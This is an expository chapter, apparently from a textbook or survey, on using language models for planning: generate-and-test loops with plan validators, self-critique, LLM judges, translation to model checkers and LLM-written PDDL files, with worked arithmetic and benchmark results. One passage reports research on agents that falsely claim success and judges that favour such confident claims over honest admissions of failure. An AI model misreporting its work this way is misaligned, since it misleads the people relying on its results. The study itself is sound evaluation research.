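A validator can stop a robot from executing an invalid plan, but the robot then has no plan. The simplest remedy, which computer scientists call generate-and-test, is to keep asking the language model for plans until one passes.

In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) proposed a general version called LLM-Modulo. An LLM writes a candidate plan, and a group of critics check it. If a critic objects, a controller puts the objections into a new prompt and the LLM tries again. The loop ends when the critics accept a plan or it reaches a maximum number of rounds. The precondition checker that Byrd and colleagues used for household tasks works similarly, but checks one action at a time.

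Hard critics check whether a plan is correct. VAL can do this for PDDL tasks, and other programs can check deadlines or budgets. Soft critics judge matters such as style, and can be LLMs because their mistakes cannot make a plan invalid. People help write the critics and clarify the task, but Kambhampati and colleagues keep them out of the loop of generating and checking plans. Someone who keeps prompting until the answer looks right may unknowingly be supplying it, like the people who questioned Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to their body language.

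### Why the loop is sound but not complete

The loop returns only plans that have passed all the hard critics. If these critics accept only valid plans, every plan the loop returns is valid, however bad the LLM is. Similarly, Fast Downward returns only valid plans even if its heuristic is bad.

The argument fails if a critic sometimes accepts an invalid plan, and repetition makes even a small flaw worse. Suppose each new plan is valid with probability p, and the critic wrongly accepts a fraction f of the invalid ones. The share of accepted plans that are invalid is then

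(1 − p)f / (p + (1 − p)f)

Suppose the check accepts every valid plan and 1% of invalid ones. About 2% of the accepted plans will be invalid if the LLM succeeds on 30% of its tries, but about 50% will be if it succeeds on only 1%. If no valid plan exists, every plan the loop accepts is invalid. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) gives an example from programming. A model wrote 15 programs that all passed the one test the loop used. One of them failed the hidden tests, but the loop didn't request another version because the program had passed its test.

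Completeness depends on the LLM, because the loop can return only plans that the LLM writes. Even if the LLM has a chance p of writing a valid plan on each try, the loop needs 1/p tries on average, and p may be tiny. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* compares this with a generator of random strings, which would eventually produce a correct plan, but far too late to be useful. Software that drops unlikely tokens may rule out every valid plan.

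### How far repetition goes

If an LLM has a 30% chance of success on every try, ten independent tries succeed with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. But an average of 30% could also mean that the LLM has a 60% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest:

| Tries allowed | Tasks solved if every task has a 30% chance | Tasks solved if half have a 60% chance and half have none |
|---|---|---|
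| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 42% |
| 5 | 83% | 49.5% |
| 10 | 97% | 50% |
| 100 | 100% | 50% |

In the mixed case, more tries never raise the success rate above 50%, and most of the gain comes from the first few. After three failures on a task, there is a 94% chance that the model cannot solve it, so the user should probably switch to another method.

For a given average success rate, independent tries solve the most tasks when every task has the same chance of being solved on each try. Ten fresh tries with a 30% average can therefore solve at most 97% of tasks. This limit is useful for judging feedback, because a loop that exceeds it must be making better tries after a rejection than at the start.

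### Results from 2024

In the early tests that Kambhampati and colleagues report, the loop with VAL solved 82% of Blocksworld tasks within 15 rounds and 70% of Logistics tasks. It solved only about 10% of disguised Blocksworld tasks, because the LLM rarely wrote a plausible plan for the critic to correct.

Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, applied the loop to travel and scheduling. In one example, GPT-4o-mini planned a three-day beach holiday and chose a room that required a longer stay. The critics named the room and a breakfast that was not in the data, and the model tried again. The table shows the share of tasks solved in one try and with ten rounds of the loop:

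| Task | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with loop | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel itinerary within a budget | 8.3% | 23.9% | 4.4% | 25.0% |
| Trip through several cities | 3.4% | 40.0% | 39.4% | 47.0% |
| Meeting friends around a city | 49.1% | 59.8% | 57.1% | 69.5% |
| Finding a free time in calendars | 56.1% | 83.3% | 72.9% | 88.8% |

GPT-4o improved on trips by more than fresh tries alone could explain, since they would raise its starting rate of 3.4% to at most about 32%. Answer format may be part of the reason. GPT-4o scored lower than the smaller GPT-4o-mini when answering directly, and the first critic checks only whether a program can read the answer. Most of the gain came from easier trips. Of the 200 trips with ten cities, GPT-4o solved none directly and six with the loop.

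*Planning in Strawberry Fields* put the loop around o1-preview. The last column below gives the ceiling for fresh tries, counting the first answer and each later round as one try:

| Task | o1-preview alone | With loop | Cost alone | Cost with loop | Ceiling for fresh tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, plans of 20 steps or more | 23.6% | 98.2% | $52 | $139 | 88% |
| Sokoban | 12.7% | 43.6% | $43 | $203 | 66% |
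| Graph colouring | 64% | 94% | $27 | $56 | almost 100% |
| Travel itinerary | 10% | 65% | $68 | $432 | 69% |
| Trip through ten cities | 4% | 15.5% | $131 | $535 | 18% |

Only the Blocksworld result is above the ceiling, so the feedback, or at least seeing the rejected plan, probably helped there. In the other four rows, fresh tries might have done as well. The generator's quality mattered more than the loop. With the smaller o1-mini, the same loop raised the score on the long Blocksworld tasks only from 0.9% to 10%.

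### Detailed feedback or a fresh try?

A fresh try uses fewer tokens than a corrected one. If every prompt includes all the earlier plans and objections, prompts get longer each round, so the total number of tokens grows with the square of the number of rounds. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested whether the extra text is worth including. The researchers gave GPT-4 100 tasks of each kind and up to 15 rounds, with a reliable program checking every answer. For the fresh tries, they sent the original prompt again with no record of earlier failures.

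| Tasks solved (%) | One try | Told only "wrong" | Told the first error | Told all errors | 15 fresh tries | 25 fresh tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 40 | 60 | 87 | 83 | 68 | 72 |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 4 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 14 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 38 | 37 | 34 | 40 | 44 |

Stechly and colleagues conclude that fresh tries keep most of the benefit and that the content of the feedback matters little. This fits the graph colouring and disguised Blocksworld results, where the differences are small, but not the ordinary Blocksworld results. There, GPT-4 solved 19 more of the 100 tasks when told the first error than when given the same number of fresh tries, a gap too large to put down to chance. It also solved 15 more than with 25 fresh tries. GPT-4 could apparently use the feedback when the names were familiar, but not when they were meaningless.

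Telling the model every error worked no better than telling it only the first. This makes sense for plans, because an invalid action leaves the later states undefined, and correcting it may remove many of the later errors. Gundawar and colleagues found the same pattern in calendar scheduling, where naming only the first error worked about as well as listing them all, and rejecting an answer without giving a reason worked worse than either.

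Feedback may help most when it includes information about what to do instead. Ray and Goyal tested this on 50 short text-adventure games, with two small models and at most four calls per game. With only the error message, the models solved 28% and 16% of the games. Giving the location of the error and the rejected command in a fixed format raised these rates only to 36% and 18%. When the feedback also listed commands possible at that point, the models solved 72% and 58%. In a smaller test with only the error message, raising the limit from four calls to eight solved no further games.

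For the invalid three-block plan, such a list would contain only two actions at step 5, when the model tries to pick up B from under A. It could pick up C or take A off B, and taking A off B would begin to correct the plan. But the games needed only two correct steps, so a list of up to 12 commands could nearly reveal the answer. Ray and Goyal also did not compare their feedback with fresh, independent tries.

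More recent planning results have the same gap. In *Towards Reliable and Robust LLM Planning*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) combined VAL with a program that infers which goal a plan seems to be aiming for, and allowed up to five rounds of feedback. GPT-4o's score on Blocksworld rose from 35.5% to 69.5%, but it scored 55.0% with the improved prompt and no feedback, so the feedback accounts for only 14.5 points of the gain. On disguised Blocksworld, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 rose from zero to about 4%. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 improved from 43.3% to 65.5%, though fresh tries without feedback might have produced much of that gain.

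Accurate feedback does not always lead a model to the correct answer. In *Feedback Friction* (2025), models receive comments from another model that has seen the correct answer. They improve over repeated attempts but stay below their target accuracy. A program can sometimes enforce a correction without relying on the model to follow it. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 21.1% to 36.1% when Gundawar and colleagues deleted rejected hotels from the travel data so that it could not choose them again.

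Corrections from practice tasks can also help a model plan for new ones. In *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, Kumar and Cohen (2026) ran DeepSeek V3 on 60 practice tasks, found the first wrong step in each answer, and added the right output for that step to the prompt. On new tasks about finding a path between two rooms, the model then succeeded 89% of the time with a single call. The best alternative, a vote among five answers, succeeded 45% of the time. This method needs no checker once the prompt is ready, but without one, about one plan in nine would contain an undetected error.

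### 102 Blocksworld tasks, three minutes each

*Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation* (Göbel, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compared fresh tries, step-by-step feedback and symbolic planning on 102 Blocksworld tasks from planning competitions, with the same 180-second limit per task. The symbolic planner, Fast Downward, ran in two LAMA configurations, one that stops at the first plan and one that keeps improving it.

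The language model was Claude Haiku 4.5, which is small and fairly cheap. In the direct approach, it wrote a complete plan, and if the plan was invalid, it started again with no information about the failure. In the agent approach, it used a simulator that carried out one action at a time and returned the new state after each. The model could also request a list of applicable actions, go back to the start, or submit a complete plan for validation.

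| | Fast Downward | Haiku, direct with retries | Haiku as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 87 (85.3%) | 65 (63.7%) | 68 (66.7%) |
| Ran out of time | 15 | 37 | 28 |
| Gave up early | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Tokens per solved task | none | 44,705 | 254,796 |

Both LAMA configurations solved the same 87 tasks. The agent solved three more tasks than the direct approach but used 5.7 times as many tokens per solution, which came to about 14.4 million more tokens across the whole test. Göbel and colleagues ran each approach only once per task, so a lead of three tasks could easily be luck.

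The direct approach made a median of two attempts on the tasks it solved and 15 on those it failed. If every task had had the same chance of being solved on each attempt, and 15 attempts had solved 63.7% of them, that chance would have been about 6.5% and the median solved task would have taken six attempts. The model evidently had a good chance on some tasks and very little on others, as in the mixed case in the earlier arithmetic, so a longer time limit would probably have helped less than the number of attempts suggests.

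The agent gave up on six tasks because it judged them unsolvable, but the direct approach found valid plans for four of them. A loop that lets the LLM decide when to stop can therefore fail on tasks that plain repetition would solve.

Göbel and colleagues suggest that the agent gained so little because the simulator reported only whether an action worked, not whether it brought the goal closer. A failed test shows a programmer that something is still wrong, but a robot hand can keep making legal moves without any sign that it is getting nowhere. This may also explain the contrast with Ray and Goyal's games. A list of possible actions helps a lot when the goal is two steps away, but Blocksworld plans in this test often had dozens of steps, and almost any legal action could be a detour. Göbel and colleagues propose adding an estimate of the distance to the goal, but they have not tested this.

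When the language model succeeded, its plans were often short. On the four tasks between numbers 50 and 60 that every approach solved, the direct approach averaged 99.5 actions, compared with 144.5 for the LAMA configuration that tries to shorten its plans. Göbel and colleagues think the model may have recalled patterns from its training data, because Blocksworld is widely documented. It could also have followed the simple method of taking every tower apart and rebuilding from the table. The plan lengths alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

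### Letting a symbolic planner finish the plan

A system can keep the good part of a faulty plan and have a symbolic planner complete it, instead of sending the plan back to the LLM. The planner starts from the state after the last kept step and searches for a way to reach the original goal. If it finds one, the combined plan is valid.

The length of a repaired plan depends on how much of the original the system keeps. If it keeps all four applicable steps of the invalid three-block plan, Fast Downward has to add six more to reach the goal, as many as it would need from scratch. If it keeps only the first two steps, which put C on the table, four more complete the six-step plan.

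In other domains, keeping too much of the LLM's plan can leave the planner unable to reach the goal. In Spanner, for example, the worker may already have reached the gate with too few spanners. The planner then has to try again from an earlier state, and it may have to discard the whole plan.

*How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal, 2025) measures how much LLM plans contribute. Its latest version covers eight models run in the summer of 2026, from small open ones to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 6 Sol. Fast Downward completed every plan, but for 60.46% of them the LLM had contributed nothing, and Fast Downward had to produce a full-length plan itself. Of the invalid plans, 58.3% broke a rule at the first action.

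These figures probably underestimate what the LLMs contributed. Armony and colleagues counted steps as progress only if they led through the same states as a reference plan, the most similar of five low-cost plans. An LLM that produced a good plan through different states might get no credit. The averages also include several small models that did badly.

The stronger models also produced plans that followed the rules but did not reach the goal. In Satellite, a domain about pointing instruments and taking images, 97% of GPT 6 Sol's plans were executable from beginning to end, but only 39% were valid. Armony and colleagues doubt that LLM plans are a useful starting point, and present their method as a way to measure plans, not a practical repair system.

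Earlier research that Armony and colleagues cite was more encouraging. It found that LPG, a symbolic planner that works by changing a flawed plan, repaired LLM plans more efficiently than it repaired random ones. But random plans are a weak baseline. Repair is justified only if starting from the LLM's plan, rather than from nothing, saves more time than the LLM takes to write it.

### What the loop costs and when to use it

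*Planning in Strawberry Fields* reports that Fast Downward solved every task in the standard PlanBench sets in about 0.12 seconds each on a personal computer, at practically no cost. On ordinary Blocksworld, o1-preview took about 40 seconds per task and cost about $42 per 100 tasks. Prices have changed since 2024, but a loop still multiplies the cost of a single answer by the number of attempts. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that using a symbolic planner can take orders of magnitude less computation when it can solve the problem.

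Anyone who has the PDDL model that VAL needs can usually give it to a symbolic planner as well. This is a serious objection to a loop built on VAL, and for ordinary classical tasks it makes sense to try Fast Downward first.

The loop is more useful when the symbolic planner runs out of time. In the experiment by Göbel and colleagues, Fast Downward failed on 15 of the 102 tasks, and the language model solved five of those with at least one of its two approaches. On one of the five, only the agent succeeded, with a plan of 186 actions. Running all the approaches side by side, with a validator to reject invalid plans, would have solved 92 tasks, compared with 87 for Fast Downward alone.

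This approach is also useful when people can write a checker but no planner can handle the whole problem. A traveller's wishes may involve prices, opening hours and a variety of attractions, and a separate short program can check each of these. Kambhampati and colleagues compare using several checkers to planning a space mission, where each expert confirms only that they have no objection. A checker can also be a simulator that doesn't use a PDDL model. A plan that passes every check can still fall short on a goal that the checks don't cover. In the experiment on meeting friends, the aim was to meet as many people as possible, but the checker tested only whether the meetings were feasible.

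Where such a checker exists, a cheap model given many tries can match an expensive one. In calendar scheduling, GPT-4o-mini solved 97% of the tasks for $2.48 in a loop of up to 50 rounds, while o1-mini solved 94% for $2.70 in one try. A very strong model may rarely need a second try. A validator would have accepted all of Astra's sliding-puzzle plans on the first attempt, so the loop would have added almost nothing to the cost while still guarding against rare failures.

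## Language models as checkers of plans

VAL and the model checkers need a formal description of the task, and most plans that people request from a chatbot don't have one. For a birthday party plan, for example, writing a PDDL file could take longer than reading the plan. A language model can check such a plan without a formal description. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), a study of agents that use websites, used a language model to check the agents' work because a language model can interpret open-ended requirements and unstructured data.

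There are three common arrangements:

- **Self-critique:** the model that wrote the plan also checks it.
- **Judging:** a different model reads the plan and gives a verdict.
- **Translation:** a model rewrites the task and the plan in a formal language, and a program such as a model checker gives the verdict.

### False acceptances and false rejections

A false acceptance occurs when a checker approves an invalid plan, and a false rejection occurs when it rejects a valid one. When a plan is checked before execution, a false acceptance usually does more harm. A false rejection requires another attempt or takes a few minutes of someone's time. After a false acceptance, the robot carries out the invalid plan, and there may be no later chance to stop it.

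The earlier formula for flawed critics, with p as the share of valid plans and f as the share of invalid plans accepted, assumed no false rejections. If the checker also rejects a share r of the valid plans, the share of accepted plans that are valid is

p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a checker accepts 85% of valid plans and 20% of invalid ones. These are roughly the rates that Stechly and colleagues measured for GPT-4 in Blocksworld, although the overall accuracy they report is lower than the two rates imply. The table shows what happens with 1,000 plans:

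| Valid plans among the 1,000 | Valid plans accepted | Invalid plans accepted | Share of accepted plans that are valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 765 | 20 | 97% |
| 500 | 425 | 100 | 81% |
| 100 | 85 | 180 | 32% |
| 20 | 17 | 196 | 8% |

The checker is equally good in every row, but its approval is worth least on hard tasks, where people need it most.

Reducing false acceptances also helps more than reducing false rejections. In the row with 500 valid plans, halving false rejections raises the last figure from 81% to only 82%, while halving false acceptances raises it to 89%. To reach 99%, the checker would have to accept fewer than one in 100 invalid plans.

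### Self-critique

Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, had GPT-4 write plans for 100 Blocksworld tasks and try again after each rejection, for up to 15 rounds. GPT-4 solved 40 tasks without checking, 55 when it checked its own plans and 88 when the plan validator VAL checked them. When checking its own plans, GPT-4 approved 92 of the final plans, and 38 of those were invalid.

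There were only 45 invalid final plans, and GPT-4 seems to have accepted 84% of them. That rate makes GPT-4 look like a worse checker than it was, because the loop stopped as soon as it approved a plan, so nearly all the final plans were ones it had approved. When Stechly and colleagues tested GPT-4 on a separate set of 500 Blocksworld plans, it accepted 19% of the invalid ones.

Stechly and colleagues also tried self-critique on other tasks, including the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24:

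| GPT-4 | Solved in one try | Solved with self-critique | Valid answers rejected | Invalid answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 15% | 19% |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 97% | 0.5% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 96% | 7% |
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 21% | 10% |

Self-critique helped in ordinary Blocksworld, although people often cite this research as showing that it makes planning worse. In disguised Blocksworld it did reduce the number of tasks solved, but only from four to none. The clearest damage was in graph colouring, where GPT-4 rejected nearly every correct answer and went on to write worse ones until it ran out of rounds. False acceptances are more dangerous than false rejections, but a checker that rejects almost everything is also useless.

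Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) later got much better results in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, using models from 2024 and up to ten rounds of critique. On Blocksworld tasks with three to five blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro's success rate rose from 49.8% to 85.5%. The rate reached 89.3% when the model critiqued each plan five times and took a majority vote, close to the 91.5% achieved with VAL as the checker. On a set of Logistics tasks, self-critique raised the model's success rate from 60.7% to 93.2%. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each gained more than 20 percentage points in Blocksworld.

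Most of the gain depended on how the prompt told the model to check. The full prompt included the PDDL domain and told the model to take each action in turn, look up its preconditions, test them, and write out the resulting state. With this prompt, success on tasks with three to seven blocks rose from about 56% to 79.5%. It fell to 74.4% when the researchers removed the domain, to 64.0% when they also removed those three steps, and to 57.5% when they no longer told the model to verify each action. With that last prompt, the model averaged 3.4 calls per task. Since writing and checking a single plan takes two calls, it must have approved a plan after one or two checks on most tasks.

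The successful prompt has the model perform a validator's checks itself. False acceptances were still the most common error. On a test set with three to seven blocks, self-critique reached 79.5%, while VAL reached 92.7%. Bohnet and colleagues argue that a perfect checker is unavailable for most planning tasks of interest, but they tested their method on PDDL tasks, where one is available. Their results therefore don't show how well the method works on a holiday plan, which has no list of preconditions to look up.

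A critic without such a procedure may add little. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues gave some of their step-by-step agents a critic, which was a separate call to the same model that saw the same history and could not query the current state. Inapplicable actions ended 66% of the episodes on solvable tasks with the critic and 67% without it. The critic's rejections also used up the agents' limited calls, so 15% of these episodes ran out, compared with 0.6% without the critic.

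### Another model as judge

Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025), in *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, had four models judge recordings of people doing household tasks in a simulated home. The judges saw only the goal and the list of actions. In a single pass, OpenAI's o4-mini found 80% of the steps that human annotators had marked as faulty, and 93% of the steps it flagged were faulty. DeepSeek-R1 found only 68%, but everything it flagged was faulty. A rule-based program found 22%.

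At o4-mini's rate, the judge would accept a plan with a single faulty step about one time in five. Many of these faults were unnecessary actions, such as picking up a remote control while cooking, which waste time but don't necessarily make a plan fail. The results are therefore only a rough guide to how often the judges would accept an invalid plan.

In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, people agreed with the model's final verdict in 43 of 50 cases and with its checks of individual steps in 41 of 50. These figures do not separate false acceptances from false rejections.

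Judges do much worse on runs in which the agent wrongly reports success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) measures how well judges can tell such runs from real successes. It uses the same kind of pairwise score as the discrimination measure described earlier, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. In customer-service tasks, no combination of model and prompt scored above 0.65, even when the judge had the full task specification. In tasks with simulated apps, GPT-4o scored only 0.537 with a checklist stating that an agent which had only read data could not have changed any. The judges also rated runs in which the agent admitted failure below runs in which it falsely reported success. These runs were already finished, but a planner's confident wording could mislead a judge in the same way before execution.

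A judge's verdicts can also change when it evaluates the same plans again. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* had GPT-5-mini evaluate the same GPT-5.4 plans three times on each of seven benchmarks. The highest and lowest measured success rates differed by 6.8 percentage points on average, and by 12 points for the tasks about meeting friends. The individual verdicts may have varied more than these averages, as with repeated planning runs.

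GPT-5-mini had a reference answer for each task, so it only had to compare two plans. Judging a new plan without a reference answer is presumably harder. Variation of this size could easily account for a difference of two or three points, but not for the paper's largest results, such as GPT-5.4's rise from 21% to 90% on one benchmark with the help of a symbolic planner.

### Translating the plan for a model checker

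In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) simplified PlanBench's plan verification task to the question of whether a plan was valid, and compared two ways of using a language model to answer it. In one condition, the language model answered directly. In the other, it saw one worked example and then wrote the task and plan as a transition system, with a temporal formula meaning that the goal is eventually true. The model checker NuSMV then tested the system against the formula. If NuSMV could not read the language model's output, the plan counted as undecided.

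| | Accuracy on decided plans | Undecided | Accepted plans that were valid | Valid plans accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, direct | 99.59% | 0% | 99.65% | 99.65% |
| GPT-5, translation | 95.89% | 6.87% | 99.44% | 93.34% |
| GPT-4o, direct | 80.37% | 0% | 97.00% | 67.99% |
| GPT-4o, translation | 52.06% | 34.61% | 59.19% | 45.54% |

The accuracy figures leave out undecided plans. With those included, translation with GPT-5 gave the right verdict on about 89% of plans. It took about three times as long as direct judgement. GPT-4o's translations were almost useless. Their acceptances were right 59% of the time, only slightly more than the share of decided plans that were valid, about 56%.

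For GPT-5, the two methods differ mainly in false rejections. The published rates imply these results per 1,000 plans:

| GPT-5 | Right verdict | False acceptance | False rejection | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 996 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Translation | 893 | 3 | 36 | 69 |

Translation probably scored lower because it gives the model many more chances to make a mistake. The model has to write out every fact in the starting state and the preconditions and effects of every action in correct NuSMV syntax, whereas a direct answer only requires the right verdict.

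The three-block task suggests why most of the wrong verdicts are rejections. The valid six-step plan passes only if all 14 of its preconditions hold. If the model omits that putting C down leaves the hand empty, NuSMV will find that the robot cannot pick up B, and the plan fails. The invalid plan passes only if a mistake hides its one fault, for example if the model omits that B is no longer clear once A is on top of it.

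In return, translation produces a transition system that people can inspect. An engineer can correct a wrong effect or add a safety rule and then run NuSMV again, which always gives the same result for the same file. But NuSMV checks only the translation, and Ramani and colleagues found that some of GPT-5's translations passed although they did not fully capture the original plan.

A system can also use temporal logic without getting any of these benefits. In Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov's *VerifyLLM* (2025), a language model translates a household instruction into a formula. A program checks the formula's syntax, but no model checker tests the plan against the formula. Instead, the language model reads the plan a few actions at a time, together with the terms that appear in the formula, and decides whether to keep, move or remove each action or insert a new one before it.

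The formula contributed very little. Grigorev and colleagues measured how similar the edited plans were to reference plans, on a scale from 0 to 1. The full system, with Claude as the checker, scored 0.183, compared with 0.178 without the formula and 0.072 without the language model's edits. The paper's tea-making example suggests why. The formula requires only that heating the water, adding the tea and serving each happen at some point, so a plan that serves the tea before heating the water satisfies it. The scores do not measure validity, since a plan can be good without resembling the reference, and some plans that resemble it fail.

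### Is checking easier than planning?

Stechly and colleagues question the common assumption that checking a plan is easier than finding one for language models, as it usually is for ordinary programs. They argue that computational complexity should not matter much if a model mostly recalls and adapts text it has seen.

Comparing a model's accuracy as a checker with its success rate as a planner cannot show whether it is better at checking than at planning. In disguised Blocksworld, GPT-4 solved 4% of tasks and gave the right verdict on 79.6% of plans, but 79.4% of the plans it checked were invalid, so a checker that rejected everything would have done almost as well. In graph colouring, GPT-4 was less accurate than a checker that rejected everything would have been.

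*Hard2Verify* (2025) has a similar problem. Three models wrote solutions to difficult mathematics problems and then marked each step of their own work as right or wrong. The share of steps they marked accurately was consistently higher than the share of steps that were right. This shows only that the models did better than approving every step, which would have made the two shares equal. The paper nevertheless takes the difference as a sign that checking is easier than solving.

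*On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (Sarrof, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect checking to be easy in some domains. It proves that transformers, the type of network behind LLMs, can learn from short plans to check longer ones in "well-formed" domains, where every effect of an action changes something. In Blocksworld, for example, a robot can only empty a full hand or fill an empty one. The network can therefore find out whether the hand is empty before step 5 of the six-step plan by counting, and transformers are good at this kind of counting. The hand starts empty (1), two actions have filled it (−2) and two have emptied it (+2), which gives 1, so it is empty.

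Counting fails when an action can have an effect that is already true. Suppose a robot with a flat battery recharges whenever it moves and loses its charge whenever it drops a ball. If it moves twice and then drops a ball, counting gives 2 − 1 = 1, but the battery is flat. The network has to find the last action that affected the battery. Sarrof and colleagues proved that some domains of this kind fall outside the class of problems for which transformers are known to generalise to longer inputs. In earlier experiments, transformers usually failed on such problems.

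Bohnet and colleagues' prompt requires the model to write out the state after every action. This should avoid much of the difficulty, because the model then needs only the latest state, but errors in updating the state can still add up over a long plan.

### Shared blind spots

A checker is less useful if it shares the planner's misunderstandings. Suppose a planner writes 100 invalid plans and an independent checker misses 5% of them, so five get through. Now suppose that 20 of the plans are invalid because the planner misunderstood a rule that the checker misunderstands in the same way. The checker accepts all 20, plus about four of the other 80. Running the checker several times and taking a vote would not help with those 20.

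Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, looked for this effect in 37 open models, using nine sets of problems in mathematics, logic and general knowledge. They measured a checker's gain as the share of correct answers among those it accepted minus the share among all answers. For the case of 500 valid plans in the earlier table, the gain would be 81 − 50 = 31 percentage points.

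Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from a checker in a different model family. Models that solved the problems better were more likely to wrongly accept answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to do so with answers from other families. The more similar two models' answers were, the less one gained from having the other check its answers.

Another possible reason, besides shared errors, is that models trained to reason often check their work before answering, which leaves fewer errors for a second check to find. Lu and colleagues searched the models' answers for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of answers from the Qwen3 family, compared with 1–2% for two older families.

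None of the nine sets contained planning tasks, and the largest model had 72 billion parameters, so the effect could be larger or smaller when a current model checks plans. An engineer can measure it by having the intended checker judge the intended planner's plans on tasks that have a validator. A false acceptance rate measured on another model's plans, or on plans that researchers deliberately altered, could be much too low.

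## Language models that write the planning model or the planner

A language model can also help with planning indirectly, by translating a request into PDDL for a symbolic planner to solve or by writing one program that plans for a whole family of tasks. Ordinary software then produces the plan, so any mistake the language model makes is in the PDDL file or the program.

### From a request to a PDDL file

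The best-known translation system is LLM+P, which Bo Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023. An LLM translates a description in ordinary language into a PDDL task, a symbolic planner solves the task, and the LLM translates the plan back into ordinary language. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) calls this the best of both worlds, because the LLM interprets the language and leaves the search to a program that guarantees correct plans.

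The planner is still sound and complete, but only for the task in the file. Neither guarantee covers the translation.

Systems differ in how much of the PDDL the LLM writes. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026), it writes only the goal. The paper is about testing video games, where an expert writes the domain model once and reuses it for hundreds of tests, and software reads the starting state from the game. In other systems, the LLM writes the whole task file, and in some it also writes the domain model. A mistake in the domain model can do more harm than one in a task file, because it can affect every task that uses the model instead of a single task.

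### A plan that is valid and useless

Suppose an LLM writes the Blocksworld domain and gets everything right except that it omits `(clear ?b)` from the preconditions of `pick-up`. The hand can now pick up a block from the table even if another block stands on it. For the three-block task, in which C starts on A, a planner can return this plan:

1. Pick up A, with C still on it.
2. Stack A on B.
3. Pick up B, with A still on it.
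4. Stack B on C.

At the end, A is on B and B is on C, as the goal requires. But no action has removed the fact that C is on A, so the three blocks form a ring. VAL accepts the plan if given the same faulty domain file, but rejects it at step 1 if given the correct one.

An optimal planner will always return a plan like this, because the correct six-step plan is still valid in the faulty model but is no longer the shortest. Lifting and stacking A and B takes all four of the shorter plan's actions, which leaves none for moving C off A.

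Mistakes that rule out too much are easier to notice. If the LLM leaves "the hand is empty" out of the starting state, no action applies and the planner reports that there is no plan. Running a planner on the file therefore catches many mistakes of this kind, but it misses those that allow too much. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2025) point out in *Planning in the Dark* that a single missing fact can stop the planner from finding a plan, and that a model that yields plans may still misdescribe the task.

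### Testing whether two files describe the same task

To measure translation accuracy, researchers compare the LLM's file with a correct reference file. Comparing the text is not enough, because the same task can be described in many ways. In the three-block task, one file might give the goal as "A on B, B on C", and another might add "C on the table", "A is clear" and "the hand is empty". These goals are equivalent because the extra facts are always true when the three blocks form this tower. With a fourth block D, they would not be equivalent, because D could be under C, on top of A or in the hand.

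Zuo and colleagues define two tasks as equivalent if one can match up their facts one to one so that the states, actions, starting state and goal states all correspond. Their program assumes that both files use the same domain model, and tests equivalence in three steps:

1. It turns each file into a graph, with a node for every object and every fact. Edges connect a fact to its objects and record their order, so "A on B" differs from "B on A".
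2. It completes each goal by adding every fact that must be true in all goal states reachable from the start.
3. It looks for a way to pair the objects in one graph with those in the other so that all the facts match.

The last step must use the same pairing for the starting state and the goal. Suppose the LLM swaps A and B in the goal and writes "B on A, A on C". The goal is still a tower of three blocks, and the starting state is still correct. But the starting state allows only one pairing, because C is the only block on top of another and A is the only block underneath another. With that pairing, the goals differ, so the program rejects the file. If the request had been for any tower of three blocks, the program would compare the starting states and goals separately, and the swap would not matter.

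Completing the goal is the hard part, because a fact belongs in the completed goal only if every plan that reaches the goal makes it true, and checking this can be as hard as planning itself. Zuo and colleagues wrote fast methods for Blocksworld, Gripper and a simplified version of Floor Tile, where robots paint tiles. The test took an average of 12 milliseconds per file in these three domains.

### Translation accuracy in 2024 and 2026

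Planetarium contains 145,918 descriptions paired with correct task files. Some descriptions list every fact, while others summarise, for example by asking the planner to turn each stack upside down. In 2024, 96.1% of GPT-4o's files were readable PDDL and 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% were equivalent to the reference. Gemma 2 27B, an open model, did best after training on the benchmark, with 34.2% of its files equivalent to the reference.

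Some errors did not come from misunderstanding the request. For example, the models often declared types for their objects, as many published versions of Blocksworld and Gripper do, although the domain files in the prompt had no types. Scores rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored this mistake.

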